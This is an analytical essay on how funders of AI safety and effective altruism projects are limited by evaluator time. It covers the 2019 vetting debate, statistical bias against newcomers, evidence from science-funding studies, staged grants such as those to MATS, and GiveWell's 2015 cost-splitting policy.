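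A funder may be slow to answer because it lacks evaluators, money or both. In 2023 an applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund wrote in the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* that they had received no reply after four months and two emails. The fund apologised. But it had also put some applications on hold that year, so an applicant in that position can't tell which shortage caused the delay.

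Global health is a useful comparison because its charities are larger and easier to measure. GiveWell, which researches and funds highly cost-effective charities, also treats research capacity as a limit on its giving, and one of its two main goals for 2026 was to expand that capacity quickly so that it could move much more money. It committed $418 million in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). A funder can evidently double its rate of giving within a year when big programmes are ready to take the money. Coefficient also relied on GiveWell's researchers by allocating $1 billion to the charities they recommend. Nobody in AI safety has a comparable list of charities that could absorb a billion dollars at once.

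### The argument over vetting in 2019

The idea that effective altruism was short of evaluators predates the AI boom. In *EA is vetting-constrained*, Alfrink (2019) asked why the movement had billions of dollars and many talented people looking for work, yet so few new organisations. Alfrink estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations could have used both the money and the people, and suspected a combination of two reasons why they hadn't. Grantmakers may have thought these groups weren't good enough, or they may have lacked the staff to find out and played safe by funding established groups or nobody.

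Alfrink's post offered two anecdotes as evidence. One startup learned after an interview that the funder lacked the expertise to evaluate its work. Another approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which promised a decision in November, then in December, then after the holidays, and at one point admitted that it didn't have the capacity to review the application properly. Alfrink posted anonymously at first to avoid harming projects that might need money from the same funders. The post also cited grants by EA Funds, a group of pooled donation funds, to argue that money mostly went to safe bets. A commenter pointed out that the post linked to a round from August 2018, and that both rounds since then had included less established projects.

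Several grantmakers replied that the shortage was elsewhere. Denise Melchin managed a fund for projects that support the effective altruism movement. Her fund had just held its first open round and received far fewer applications than she expected. She funded about a quarter of them and felt reasonably sure that about half fell short. She often looked further into the borderline quarter, but this only confirmed her first impression. She had time to spare, and thought that mentoring and active outreach to people who might start projects were missing. A year later the fund was still receiving only about 12 applications per round. In 2021 a manager of its successor said in *EA Infrastructure Fund ask us anything* that the fund had plenty of money but was short of promising applications.

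Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, thought Alfrink was pointing in roughly the right direction. Open Philanthropy had already funded some of the easy cases, and each new grant now took more effort, which raised the hours per case in the formula. An applicant might have a vague idea, an inexperienced team, or goals that differed from the funder's, and the grantmaker had to help with these problems before feeling comfortable with the grant. Zabel wanted more experienced people who could act as both grantmakers and mentors. She suspected that lowering the bar for funding would be bad for the world, though she found it hard to explain why.

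Jan Kulveit, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, thought the scarcest resource was the time of senior people with expertise and good judgment. A grantmaker who receives a complicated proposal about AI alignment often has to ask an expert, and there are few experts whose opinion settles the matter. Adding staff at the funders would therefore help less than people expected. Suppose that in the invented example every investigation also needs five hours from one of ten experts, who can each spare 200 hours a year. The experts can handle only 400 cases, so the field makes 160 grants worth $160 million, even if it doubles the number of grantmakers.

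One commenter disagreed with Kulveit, noting that venture capitalists are rarely leading experts in the fields they invest in and rely heavily on the strength of the founding team. Another made the more general point that standards can be low enough to require no vetting or so high that no amount is sufficient. Whether a funder has too few evaluators therefore depends on how good a project must be to get funded and how sure the funder wants to be.

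These accounts can all be true, because they describe different funders. Melchin's small fund lacked applicants, while a funder of AI research could have too many difficult cases and too few experts. Alfrink returned to the subject in 2021 and thought the problem had become more relevant, with many more new initiatives and even more unspent money. Alfrink had also given one project a 20 percent chance of being funded, seen it rejected without explanation, and correctly calculated that the rejection contained about 0.3 bits of information (log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32). If funders are too busy to explain their rejections, applicants can't learn to write better proposals, so the shortage of evaluators' time gradually causes a shortage of good proposals too.

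### Whether AI safety already has enough grantmakers

The 2019 argument resumed in the comments on Muehlhauser's post. One commenter assumed that AI safety had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. At around ten people per organisation, each grantmaker would be responsible for about three organisations. That seems like a light workload, particularly since many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and don't need grants.

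A Coefficient grantmaker, speaking personally, replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the better comparison was with everyone who could be working on AI safety if they had funding, because much of a grantmaker's work is to bring new people into the field. The commenter wasn't convinced, arguing that almost anyone on Earth could count as a potential worker and that at some point a field has too many people handing out money and too few doing the work.

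The invented numbers from earlier illustrate the objection. If 1,400 people work in 140 organisations and each organisation needs a 20-hour renewal every year, renewals take 2,800 hours, less than 5 percent of the 60,000 available. Even a full 60-hour investigation of every organisation would take only 14 percent. Fifty grantmakers can easily handle the existing field, so any shortage of time must come from applications from newcomers, small grants to individuals and the search for founders. Another commenter added that legal and administrative costs rise with the number of grants almost regardless of their size, which makes small grants expensive for their size.

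Muehlhauser expects his team's new hires to spend most of their time on strategy and creating new organisations, so the case for more grantmakers depends heavily on whether they are good at that work. One commenter argued that AI safety seems to have a lot of money but few strong applicants, so funders might do better to stop hiring and send their own people to do direct work. The commenter also expected active grantmaking to be very hard and wanted to see how often it succeeds. Muehlhauser reports "strong success" so far, including founders from outside his team's usual networks who have built large organisations, but his post gives no success rate.

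Others outside the funders also think the shortage is of organisations. In *The Flood*, Leicht says that only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington can use the money that AI employees may soon want to spend on policy. If donors all turn to those few groups, they may overextend them and provoke a backlash. More evaluators wouldn't solve this problem unless they also helped start new groups. Muehlhauser could agree with nearly all of this, since he wants to hire people to found new groups. The remaining dispute is over whether a grantmaker's time reliably produces good organisations.

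### Why well-known organisations still lack money

Another objection under the post, from a commenter whom Muehlhauser calls Scott, is harder to answer. Scott named five organisations, all well known in the field, that could each put another $10 million to good use: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. Scott has sometimes been a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where people without years of AI safety experience work for a month or two and direct millions of dollars to groups like these. Either this works, and Coefficient should be able to spend its idle money the same way, or it doesn't, and the fund may be doing harm.

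Suppose each of the five could use its $10 million at 1.5 times the bar and took 20 hours to evaluate. By the surplus formula, each grant would produce $250,000 of surplus per hour of evaluation, twice as much as the $5 million renewal, so these grants should be among the first that a busy funder makes. Evaluating all five would take 100 hours, so a shortage of evaluators can't explain why such obvious cases would wait for long.

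Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient likes can still have a funding gap:

- The organisation wants a wider range of funders, and money from anyone other than Coefficient is harder to find.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to clear Coefficient's bar.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient can't afford to check every grantee's claims again every few months.
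- It is waiting for Coefficient to investigate a renewal or expansion, and no one will be free to do so soon.

He added that Scott might not have heard about a large grant Coefficient had just approved. Another commenter noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

Only the last two reasons involve a shortage of evaluators. Checking each of 140 organisations every three months, for 20 hours each time, would take 11,200 hours a year, or nearly a fifth of the hypothetical field's capacity. That would be a burden, but a feasible one. An organisation that limits how much it accepts from one donor would still have a funding gap however many grantmakers Coefficient had.

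The bar is the hardest of the four to reconcile with the complaint about idle money. If $30 million would otherwise sit unspent for a year, funding a project slightly below the bar is better than funding nothing, unless the money will do more good later. Coefficient may well believe it will, since better organisations could exist in a year or two. But Muehlhauser also argues that transformative AI may be close and that the field has to build quickly, which is a reason to think money spent later will do less good. A funder can hold both views, but it then needs to explain why waiting is better than funding the best projects just below the bar.

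Scott's dilemma can be resolved. A temporary evaluator with good common sense can probably see that a well-known organisation deserves more money, but an unknown team with a confusing plan takes much longer to judge. Muehlhauser says he would happily fund many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recent grantees but has private information that makes him doubtful about some. The fund could therefore be useful despite occasional mistakes, and Coefficient could still lack the time to judge difficult cases. If so, the shortage mostly hurts newcomers, and the five famous names are poor examples of it.

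### What data would settle it

One commenter suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of the four reasons applies to each organisation that asks both funders for money. If Coefficient published the totals, outsiders could see how much of the gap comes from staff shortages and how much from the funding bar or from limits on a single donor's share. This would take little work, because Coefficient's staff presumably know the answer for most of their grantees.

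Funders would have to publish how many applications they receive, how many they reject without a proper investigation and how long the others wait to show what happens to newcomers. They could also fully investigate a random sample of the proposals they turned down for lack of time. If 40 percent met the funder's standard, the shortage would be leaving many good projects unfunded, whereas 2 percent would suggest that the quick rejections were mostly right. Funders could replace the invented numbers in the formula by recording hours per case separately for renewals, applications and new organisations. A record of how the new organisations fared would address the doubts about active grantmaking.

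Staff changes are another way to test this. If Muehlhauser is right, the team's total spending should rise or fall by tens of millions of dollars when a grantmaker joins or leaves. If colleagues absorb most of the work, spending will barely change. If the team lacks good proposals, a new grantmaker will lead to longer investigations and about the same number of grants.

Coefficient's accounts for 2026 will provide a cruder check. In May, Muehlhauser expected to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI that year. By September, Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion in total, and TNW reports that roughly half of that was for GiveWell's charities. That leaves about $1 billion for everything else, including biosecurity and farm animal welfare, so either the AI teams were on track to give less than Muehlhauser expected or the two totals count different things. A shortfall would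 support his explanation if the teams still had money at the end of the year because they lacked the time to spend it.

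## Why short evaluations favour applicants with a track record

Grantmakers who are short of time tend to put off small applications from newcomers, because other work yields more per hour. Newcomers are also at a disadvantage once their application is read. A quick look produces little evidence about a particular project, so even a grantmaker who reasons perfectly and has nothing against newcomers has to rely on what is usual for applicants of that kind.

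### How an evaluator arrives at an estimate

Before opening an application, a grantmaker has a rough idea of how much good similar applicants' projects do. Statisticians call this the prior. It has a mean, which is the average value of such projects, and a variance, which is large if they differ a lot. Reading the proposal and talking to the applicant then gives the grantmaker a signal, an imperfect reading of how good this particular project is. The noise variance describes how far such readings usually stray from the truth. If the values and the errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate is:

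estimate = prior mean + w × (signal − prior mean)

w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. When w is close to 0, the grantmaker learns almost nothing from the application and relies on the average. As w approaches 1, the grantmaker can rely almost entirely on the reading.

A hypothetical funder supports projects it estimates to be worth at least 1.0. Newcomers' projects are worth 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. One newcomer's project is worth 1.3, and the grantmaker's initial estimate happens to be exactly right. But the grantmaker can't know that, so they discount the estimate towards the newcomers' average.

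| | Short look | Longer look |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1 | 0.5 |
| w | 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5 | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 |
| Estimate | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.14 |
| Decision | Reject | Fund |

The funder rejects a deserving project after the short evaluation, but the grantmaker hasn't reasoned badly. Newcomers who are rated 1.3 after a short evaluation are worth 0.9 on average, and only about 44 percent of them clear the bar. A longer evaluation would identify more of those 44 percent, but halving the standard deviation of the noise takes four times as many hours if every hour brings equally good and independent evidence.

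Now add groups that the funder has known for years. Their projects are worth 1.2 on average and vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula gives the lowest signal at which each kind of applicant gets a grant:

| | Short look | Longer look |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| Known group | 0.2 | 0.8 |

After a short evaluation, a known group can seem far below the bar and still get its grant, because the grantmaker attributes most of the bad impression to noise. A known group whose new project is truly worth only 0.8 has a 73 percent chance of funding, compared with 42 percent for a newcomer worth 1.3. The longer evaluation exposes more of the weak projects by known groups, which lowers the first figure to 50 percent, and helps good newcomers, which raises the second to 64 percent.

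### References, networks and deference

A track record includes anything that lets a funder form a view quickly, such as past results, credentials or the word of someone the funder trusts. *EA is vetting-constrained* describes a funder that rejected a startup whose project it lacked the expertise to evaluate. When the startup pressed for feedback, the funder was unusually open, explaining that "we rely more on the strength and quality of references". A reference adds evidence quickly, but its reliability depends on whether the grantmaker knows the person giving it. Praise from a stranger is worth much less than the same praise from a former colleague, so a grantmaker can rate two equally able applicants very differently because of whom the applicants know.

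Personal acquaintance has a similar effect. A grantmaker who has talked with an applicant at conferences for three years has in effect done many hours of evaluation before the application arrives. In the 2019 discussion, Denise Melchin also wrote that all her fund's grantees before its first open round had come through its personal network. Claire Zabel listed not knowing the people involved as one reason a case took more effort to vet. Neither was describing favouritism, but funders start with much less reliable evidence about an able applicant who lives far from them or comes from another profession.

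Funders add to the problem when they defer to each other, though deferring is sensible for a funder that lacks expertise. In the invented example, four independent short evaluations that each came out at 1.3 would be as informative as one longer evaluation, and the combined estimate would be 1.14. If three funders defer to the fourth, as happened to the other startup in Alfrink's post, the applicant gets only one short evaluation and an estimate of 0.9.

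### The case for preferring known applicants

Past results are useful evidence about an applicant. In research on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), applicants' earlier funding and output predicted moderately well how often other scientists cited the resulting papers. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* says that one of the funder's most consistent findings is that past performance predicts future results. Coefficient gives no data for this, but it would be surprising if people who had run several good projects were no better than average at running the next one.

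Funders also face a risk of adverse selection, because the projects still looking for money may be the ones that other funders examined and turned down. Suppose 30 percent of newcomers' projects are good, and a funder who investigates rejects 40 percent of the good ones and 80 percent of the weak ones. After three independent rejections, a project's chance of being good falls from 30 percent to about 5 percent. If only one of those funders investigated and the other two deferred, the chance is still about 18 percent. A grantmaker who treats every rejection as a considered judgment will therefore be much too pessimistic about such a project. 80,000 Hours says part of the job is working out whether others passed on a project for good reasons, which is far easier if funders tell each other why they said no.

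Funders also have work to do after making a grant. A funder that checks in twice a year can't supervise an inexperienced team closely, and any time it spends on supervision leaves less for other grants. A known group usually needs less supervision.

Bad projects can also do harm, which is a stronger reason for caution than wasted money. Coefficient gives the example of a badly run advocacy campaign that sets back its own cause. Grantmakers often told 80,000 Hours that they didn't think a particular person would come across well on Capitol Hill. A clumsy first meeting with a congressional office could make it harder for the next group to get one. The argument is weaker for a researcher who wants six months' salary to study a technical question, since the most likely bad outcome is that nothing comes of it. Funders would do well to be most cautious about projects that could damage other people's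 work.

A track record is mostly evidence of what an organisation did with its earlier money, and its next dollar may do much less good. In the 2018 EA Funds payout that Alfrink criticised, the grantmaker sensed that the established recipients had become much less short of money, and suggested they spend the grants on things like child care and better electronics. These purchases may have been useful, but past achievements are a poor guide to whether the purchases did more good than a new group's first salary would have. Alfrink would have been very surprised if every established organisation did better work per extra dollar than every new one. That seems right, but it doesn't help a busy grantmaker choose among the new ones.

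### What science funders' records show

Science funders have kept far better records than AI safety funders, and several researchers have used those records to study how past success affects later funding.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch grant programme for recent PhD graduates. The Matthew effect is the tendency of early success to bring further success. It is hard to measure because early winners may simply be better scientists, but the Dutch programme ranked applicants by score and funded everyone above a fixed line. Applicants just above and just below the line had almost identical scores, so luck largely decided which of them won, and the grant itself probably caused any later difference between the two groups.

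| | Narrow winners | Narrow losers |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59 percent | 40 percent |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26 percent | 10 percent |
| Later became full professors | 28 percent | 19 percent |

Over eight years, applicants who narrowly won a first grant of €250,000 received about €180,000 more in later funding than those who narrowly missed it. The first grant didn't measurably increase the winners' publications or citations, so reviewers had no visible improvement in their work to reward. The earlier award may have impressed the reviewers, or the winners may have had more time to write a good second proposal.

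Part of the gap arose because narrow losers were less likely to apply again. Among those who did, about 44 percent of the narrow winners succeeded, compared with 25 percent of the narrow losers. Had the losers applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25 percent of the time, about 15 percent of them would have won instead of 10. On this rough calculation, discouragement explains almost a third of the gap. The true share could differ, because people who reapply after a rejection aren't a random sample of the losers.

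A newer and much larger dataset, covering 109,624 applications to fourteen programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America, suggests that the Dutch result was unusually strong. Near the funding line, 20 percent of funded applicants and 18 percent of unfunded ones won a later grant, a gap small enough to be chance. In a statistical model of all the applicants, earlier winners did have a clear advantage, mainly because they applied more often. A typical funded applicant had a 36 percent chance of applying again within five years, compared with 29 percent for an unfunded one. Earlier funding didn't reliably raise applicants' review scores.

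So in science, reviewers' bias towards past winners may matter less than the loss of rejected applicants from the next round. Something similar could easily happen in AI safety, where a rejected founder may take a job at a company and never apply again. Bol and colleagues suggest telling rejected applicants how close they came. A grantmaker who rejected a project at an estimate of 0.9 could do this in one sentence.

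Some advantage for past winners is appropriate, as *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* allows, because researchers differ in quality. But repeated rounds of funding can exaggerate those differences. A funder's ability to correct for this depends on how much its evaluators learn from an application beyond what is in the applicant's CV.

Reviewers do seem to learn something beyond an applicant's reputation. Among more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15 percent fewer citations, even among applicants with similar publications, past grants and institutions. It was also associated with 22 percent fewer papers in the most cited 0.1 percent, which suggests that the reviewers had some ability to spot exceptional work. But the data cover only funded projects, so we can't use them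 to judge how good the rejected newcomers were.

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the 102,740 grants from this set that reviewers had placed in the top 20 percent. These grants matter most because the NIH seldom funds anything ranked lower. Within this group, the scores accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in productivity. In a random pair of grants, one with above-median citations and one with below-median citations, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Even among grants with the best possible score, 17 percent produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that the NIH could save effort by choosing within the top 20 percent at random or according to its own priorities.

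The two findings are compatible, because reviewers can separate good proposals from bad ones much more easily than they can rank the good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* similarly reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the top ones, and that expertise made little difference. If grantmakers are similar, a short evaluation is enough to reject the hopeless applications, but they will be tempted to decide borderline ones by track record.

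### Whether a longer look helps

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) provides real numbers for the formula. It uses 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to calculate the reliability of a single review, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from the reviewers or chance. This reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and it equals w if we treat the average opinion of many reviewers as the truth.

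Those weights are much lower than the 0.5 for the short look in the invented example. A newcomer who looked like a 1.3 would get an estimate of between 0.64 and 0.73. Averaging each application's reviews raised the reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65, which would raise the newcomer's estimate to between 0.90 and 1.02. The funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Even these figures may overstate how accurate the reviews were, because reviewers can agree and all be wrong.

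Closer reading helped surprisingly little. Reviewers assigned to assess an application in depth disagreed only about 6 percent less than ordinary panel members, and outside experts disagreed roughly 15 percent more. The longer look in the invented example halved the noise, but nothing in the Norwegian data suggests that a funder can achieve this by having someone read the same document more carefully, and collecting several independent opinions would reduce the noise more.

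The comparison is a little unfair to grantmakers. Hesselberg and colleagues compared reviewing roles and didn't measure hours, and their reviewers scored applications on a fixed scale. A grantmaker with 60 hours can call an applicant's former colleagues, ask the applicant to explain a confusing step, and look at work outside the proposal. These steps bring in new evidence, so a longer investigation probably reduces the noise more in AI safety than it did in Norway.

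More time won't remove a bias that most evaluators share. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, had 142 researchers at a US medical school each score 15 proposals, assigned at random from a set of 150, without knowing who had written them. Highly novel proposals got lower scores, though a little more novelty raised the score of a conventional proposal. Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, probably because they noticed more of the faults.

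The results suggest that evaluators underrate very novel work, although Boudreau and colleagues couldn't rule out that such proposals really are worse. Noise alone would make scores for unfamiliar ideas less precise, but not lower on average. A newcomer with a strange idea may therefore be marked down twice, first because evaluators start from the low average for newcomers and again because they underrate the idea. Hiding applicants' names would help only with the first problem. A few funders with the same bias against novel work could narrow the range of ideas in the whole field.

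These studies apply only partly to AI safety. Almost everyone who applies for a research grant in the Netherlands or at the NIH has a doctorate and a list of publications. AI safety funders receive applications from students, engineers and former officials, whose projects probably vary much more in value. A larger prior variance raises w, so an AI safety grantmaker should let the signal move the estimate further than a science reviewer should. The studies also judge success mainly by citations and later grants, which would be poor measures of a new advocacy group's success.

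### Betting on rare successes

Because newcomers' projects vary widely in value, exceptional ones are also more common among them. In the invented example, about 0.6 percent of newcomers' projects are worth more than three times the bar, compared with less than 0.02 percent of known groups' projects. Coefficient expects a few such successes to account for a disproportionate share of the good it does, and calls its approach hits-based giving. It would be equally willing to pay $1 million to prevent exactly 500 deaths or for a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000.

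Coefficient takes its risks mostly on ideas, so its willingness to take them may not help newcomers much. It looks for people with excellent records even when their approach is unproven. One of its best-known hits was its support for David Baker, who used AI to design proteins and later won a Nobel Prize. His plan was unorthodox, but he was already a leader in the field. Coefficient also thinks its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and it treats uncertainty as a practical reason to prefer safer grants, much like the discount in the formula.

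A hits-based funder needs to make many grants. Roughly 4 percent of venture capital investments return more than ten times the money. If grants succeeded at the same rate, a donor who made five would have an 82 percent chance of no big success, while a donor who made a hundred would have a 2 percent chance. But evaluating a hundred grants takes many hours, which are already in short supply.

### Small first grants

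A funder can reduce the cost of a mistake by making a small grant first and using the results to decide on the next one. Open Philanthropy has called a related idea "giving to learn", meaning that a funder sometimes has to make grants to discover what opportunities exist.

Suppose the newcomer with an estimate of 0.9 wants $1 million. The funder first gives $100,000, and the results give a second reading as noisy as the short look. If this reading also comes out at 1.3, the estimate rises to about 1.03 and the newcomer gets the $1 million. About 40 percent of such newcomers would get the larger grant. Each first grant does about $10,000 less good on average than a grant at the bar, because it goes to a project slightly below it. The chance to follow up the promising ones is worth about $118,000. Uncertainty about newcomers is therefore useful when the funder can stop or expand after the first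 grant, although it is a drawback when the funder must decide everything at once.

The gain depends on how informative the first grant is. If its results are three times as noisy, the chance to follow up is worth only about $27,000. Three months of research on a hard problem may well produce no visible results, even from an excellent researcher. A second decision also takes more of the grantmaker's time, and some good people won't leave a secure job for a three-month grant. Staged grants therefore work better for projects that show results early, such as training courses, than for those that take years.

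The housing reform movement is an example from outside existential risk. Coefficient was the first major funder of activists who wanted cities to allow more homes, and it gave more after they proved unexpectedly credible and influential.

### What the MATS grants can prove

In AI safety, the usual example is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which gives new researchers mentors, talks and workshops. Coefficient's Alexander Berger says the funder first granted $250,000 to what became MATS in 2019, when it was a side project of students affiliated with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The funder then recommended about $1 million for the second cohort. By May 2025 it was recommending $23.6 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*, which copies the funder's grant records.

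The grant records don't fit the 2019 date well. Open Philanthropy's page on the second cohort refers to earlier support in November 2021, and Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* mentions support for the Stanford initiative in January 2021. Open Philanthropy did recommend $250,000 for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the charity that later received the MATS money, but that grant paid for engineers to work with a different research centre. Berger may have the year wrong or mean another grant. Either way, Open Philanthropy funded small cohorts before large ones.

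The 2021 dates would also mean that the students belonged to an initiative the funder was already supporting when it first paid for MATS. They had a short track record but were already connected to the funder. MATS would then be good evidence that staged grants can work, but weaker evidence that they help people outside a funder's network.

MATS's results look impressive, but it is unclear how much the programme contributed to them. Ryan Kidd, writing for MATS while it was raising money, reported that 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 worked on AI safety and that 10 percent had founded organisations or teams in the field. Berger says MATS now admits only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and people that able and motivated might have found their way into AI safety without it. The size of the later grants doesn't settle the question either, since it mostly reflects the same funder's opinion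 of its own earlier choice.

Even if MATS has been as valuable as its funder believes, one success isn't enough to estimate how often small grants to unproven teams succeed. If Coefficient made 20 such grants at $250,000 each to find one MATS, it spent about $5 million, which would be a bargain, but 1,000 grants would have cost $250 million and taken a great many hours to evaluate. Coefficient names some disappointments, including pandemic preparedness advocacy that failed to win most of the funding it sought, but it doesn't publish a success rate for first grants.

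MATS could test its own effect by comparing the applicants it narrowly admitted with those it narrowly rejected, as Bol and colleagues did in the Netherlands. Coefficient could make a similar comparison among groups whose first applications fell close to its funding bar. Its grant investigators already forecast each grant's odds of success and track how the forecasts turn out, so it could also publish the results for every first grant under, say, $500,000, including those that drew no further attention.

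## How the largest funder divides costs with other donors

A grantmaker who likes a project has to decide how much of the project's budget to pay. If other donors learn that a very rich funder will pay for everything that meets its standards, they have little reason to give to the same field, and the funder ends up paying costs that they would have shared.

Good Ventures faced this problem in 2015 with charities in global health. GiveWell, which was then building Open Philanthropy with Good Ventures, had investigated these charities about as thoroughly as it could, and Good Ventures was open to giving them anything from nothing to more than $100 million. If Good Ventures had filled every funding gap, GiveWell would have stopped recommending the charities to individual donors. GiveWell expected those donors to give tens of millions of dollars that year and thought they could give far more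 in future.

### Funging, matching and splitting

GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three policies. Under one, "funging" (from "fungible"), the large donor waits to see what others give and fills the remaining gap. Most individuals give in December, so Good Ventures could have paid the remainder in February. Each charity would get its full budget, and Good Ventures would spend no more than necessary. But an individual's gift would only reduce what Good Ventures paid, so anyone who understood the arrangement would have a reason to stop giving. GiveWell thought most donors wouldn't notice this on their own, but it didn't want its recommendations to appeal only to people who misunderstood them.

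Under matching, Good Ventures gives a dollar for every dollar from individuals, which strengthens their incentive to give. But individuals then decide how much Good Ventures gives and to which charities, and the result could be far from what its advisers think best.

Under splitting, Good Ventures works out a fair share of the gap and pays exactly that, whatever anyone else does. Suppose a charity needs $10 million and individuals raise their giving from $4 million to $5 million:

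| Policy | Good Ventures pays at first | Good Ventures pays afterwards | Increase in the charity's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funging | $6 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Matching | $4 million | $5 million | $2 million |
| Splitting, with a half share | $5 million | $5 million | $1 million |

With splitting, an extra dollar from an individual adds a dollar to the charity's funding, just as it would if Good Ventures didn't exist, but the charity can fall short of what it needs. If individuals stop at $4 million, it gets $9 million even though Good Ventures could easily afford the rest. GiveWell chose splitting for 2015 as the least bad option for dealing with thousands of donors it couldn't negotiate with. It noted that two large donors can often agree directly on who pays what.

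### The 2015 calculation

GiveWell didn't want the most valuable work to go unfunded for the sake of good incentives, so it treated some gaps as "must-fund". These came to $24.9 million. It also added up a wider set of gaps that were clearly better than giving cash to very poor people and that would suit individual donors. Its recommendation to Good Ventures was the larger of two amounts:

- 100 percent of the must-fund gaps, or $24.9 million
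- 50 percent of the wider set, or about $44.4 million

The wider set must therefore have been about $88.8 million, and Good Ventures granted $44.4 million. If the must-fund gaps had been $60 million, Good Ventures would have granted that amount instead.

GiveWell also described the policy as paying for all of the must-fund gaps and half of the others, but that would have cost Good Ventures more than the formula did. The must-fund gaps seem to have been part of the wider set. If so, paying half of the remaining $63.9 million would have brought the total to about $57 million. The formula counts the must-fund money towards Good Ventures' half, which left $19.5 million for the other gaps, or about 31 percent of the amount they needed.

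The calculation doesn't show that half is the right share. GiveWell chose a round number largely so that nobody would suspect it of basing the share on a forecast of what individuals would give, which would have amounted to funging.

### Hoffman's objections

In *GiveWell*, a critical series of blog posts, Hoffman asked what Good Ventures would have to believe for partial funding to make sense. The "bold claim" is that its other grants would do more good than the charities. If so, it should give the charities nothing, or at least cut its support until the claim is no longer true. The "mild claim" is that the charities are better than Good Ventures' other options, but that other donors' alternatives are even worse than those options. In that case, Good Ventures should give the charities as little as it can get away with.

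Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, replied that the 2015 view had been close to the mild claim. He and his colleagues had guessed, with very low confidence, that the last dollar Good Ventures would give would do slightly less good than a dollar given to the charities. Fully funding the charities would have made Good Ventures' money do slightly more good and other donors' money do less, and they thought the loss would outweigh the gain. They also had little time to decide and worried that full funding would be hard to reverse.

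The disagreement depends on what individual donors would do with the money they saved. Suppose Good Ventures pays $10 million that individuals would otherwise have given. The charities receive the same amount as before, Good Ventures has $10 million less for later grants, and individuals have $10 million more to spend. This is an improvement only if the individuals find a better use for the money than those later grants. They may well do so if they are careful donors who look for promising new projects, but they probably won't if they lose interest in giving and spend the money on themselves.

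Hoffman also thought the split was unfair because a donor of Good Ventures' size should pay more than 80 percent. Karnofsky answered that individual giving would probably grow, but would grow less if Good Ventures paid for everything, so 50 percent was within the range of a fair long-run share. The right percentage depends on how strongly individuals respond to a large donor's policy, and neither of them had evidence on that.

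Hoffman's other main complaint was that partial funding misleads people. A donor who sees that a charity still needs money for bed nets will assume that money is scarce, when in fact a foundation with billions has chosen not to pay. Karnofsky said that the donor's basic belief was true, because the nets wouldn't arrive without the gift. That seems right as long as the foundation keeps to its share, but if it quietly filled the gap later, it would have misled the donor.

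### From a fair share to a cap

The 2015 rule lasted only a year. By December 2016, in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) had tentatively adopted something like the bold claim. He imagined four independent developments, such as finding billions of dollars' worth of good projects in AI safety, and gave each a 10 percent chance of making the last dollar five times as good as a gift to the charities. The chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. Even if the last dollar were worth nothing when none of them happened, its expected value would be 0.34 × 5, or 1.7 times that of giving to the charities now. He still recommended $50 million for the charities, mainly because he didn't want to make a large cut based on such an unstable view.

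Since then, Good Ventures hasn't based its gifts to the charities on the size of their funding gaps. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that year's sum mainly as an attempt to bring Coefficient's and GiveWell's funding bars level. Coefficient lowered its global health bar at the same time, from about 2,000 to about 1,000. The $1 billion was roughly as much as GiveWell expected to grant that year, so Good Ventures was no longer leaving half for other donors.

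Splitting continued elsewhere in a looser form. In 2016 Karnofsky still called it the default for the hardest cases of donor coordination. He later said that Open Philanthropy had never had a firm 50 percent limit but was nervous about being a group's only funder. It sometimes supplied 95 percent of a budget. When it calculated a fair share for groups concerned with the long-term future, it estimated how much money all suitable donors had available and paid in proportion to its own share, often about two thirds.

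In AI safety today, the organisations themselves often limit the largest funder's share. Coefficient Giving says many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. A group with several funders is safer if one leaves, and policy groups may need donors whose politics or nationality suit the people they are trying to persuade. In 2015, by contrast, Karnofsky said that protecting the charities' independence had played no part in the decision to split costs.

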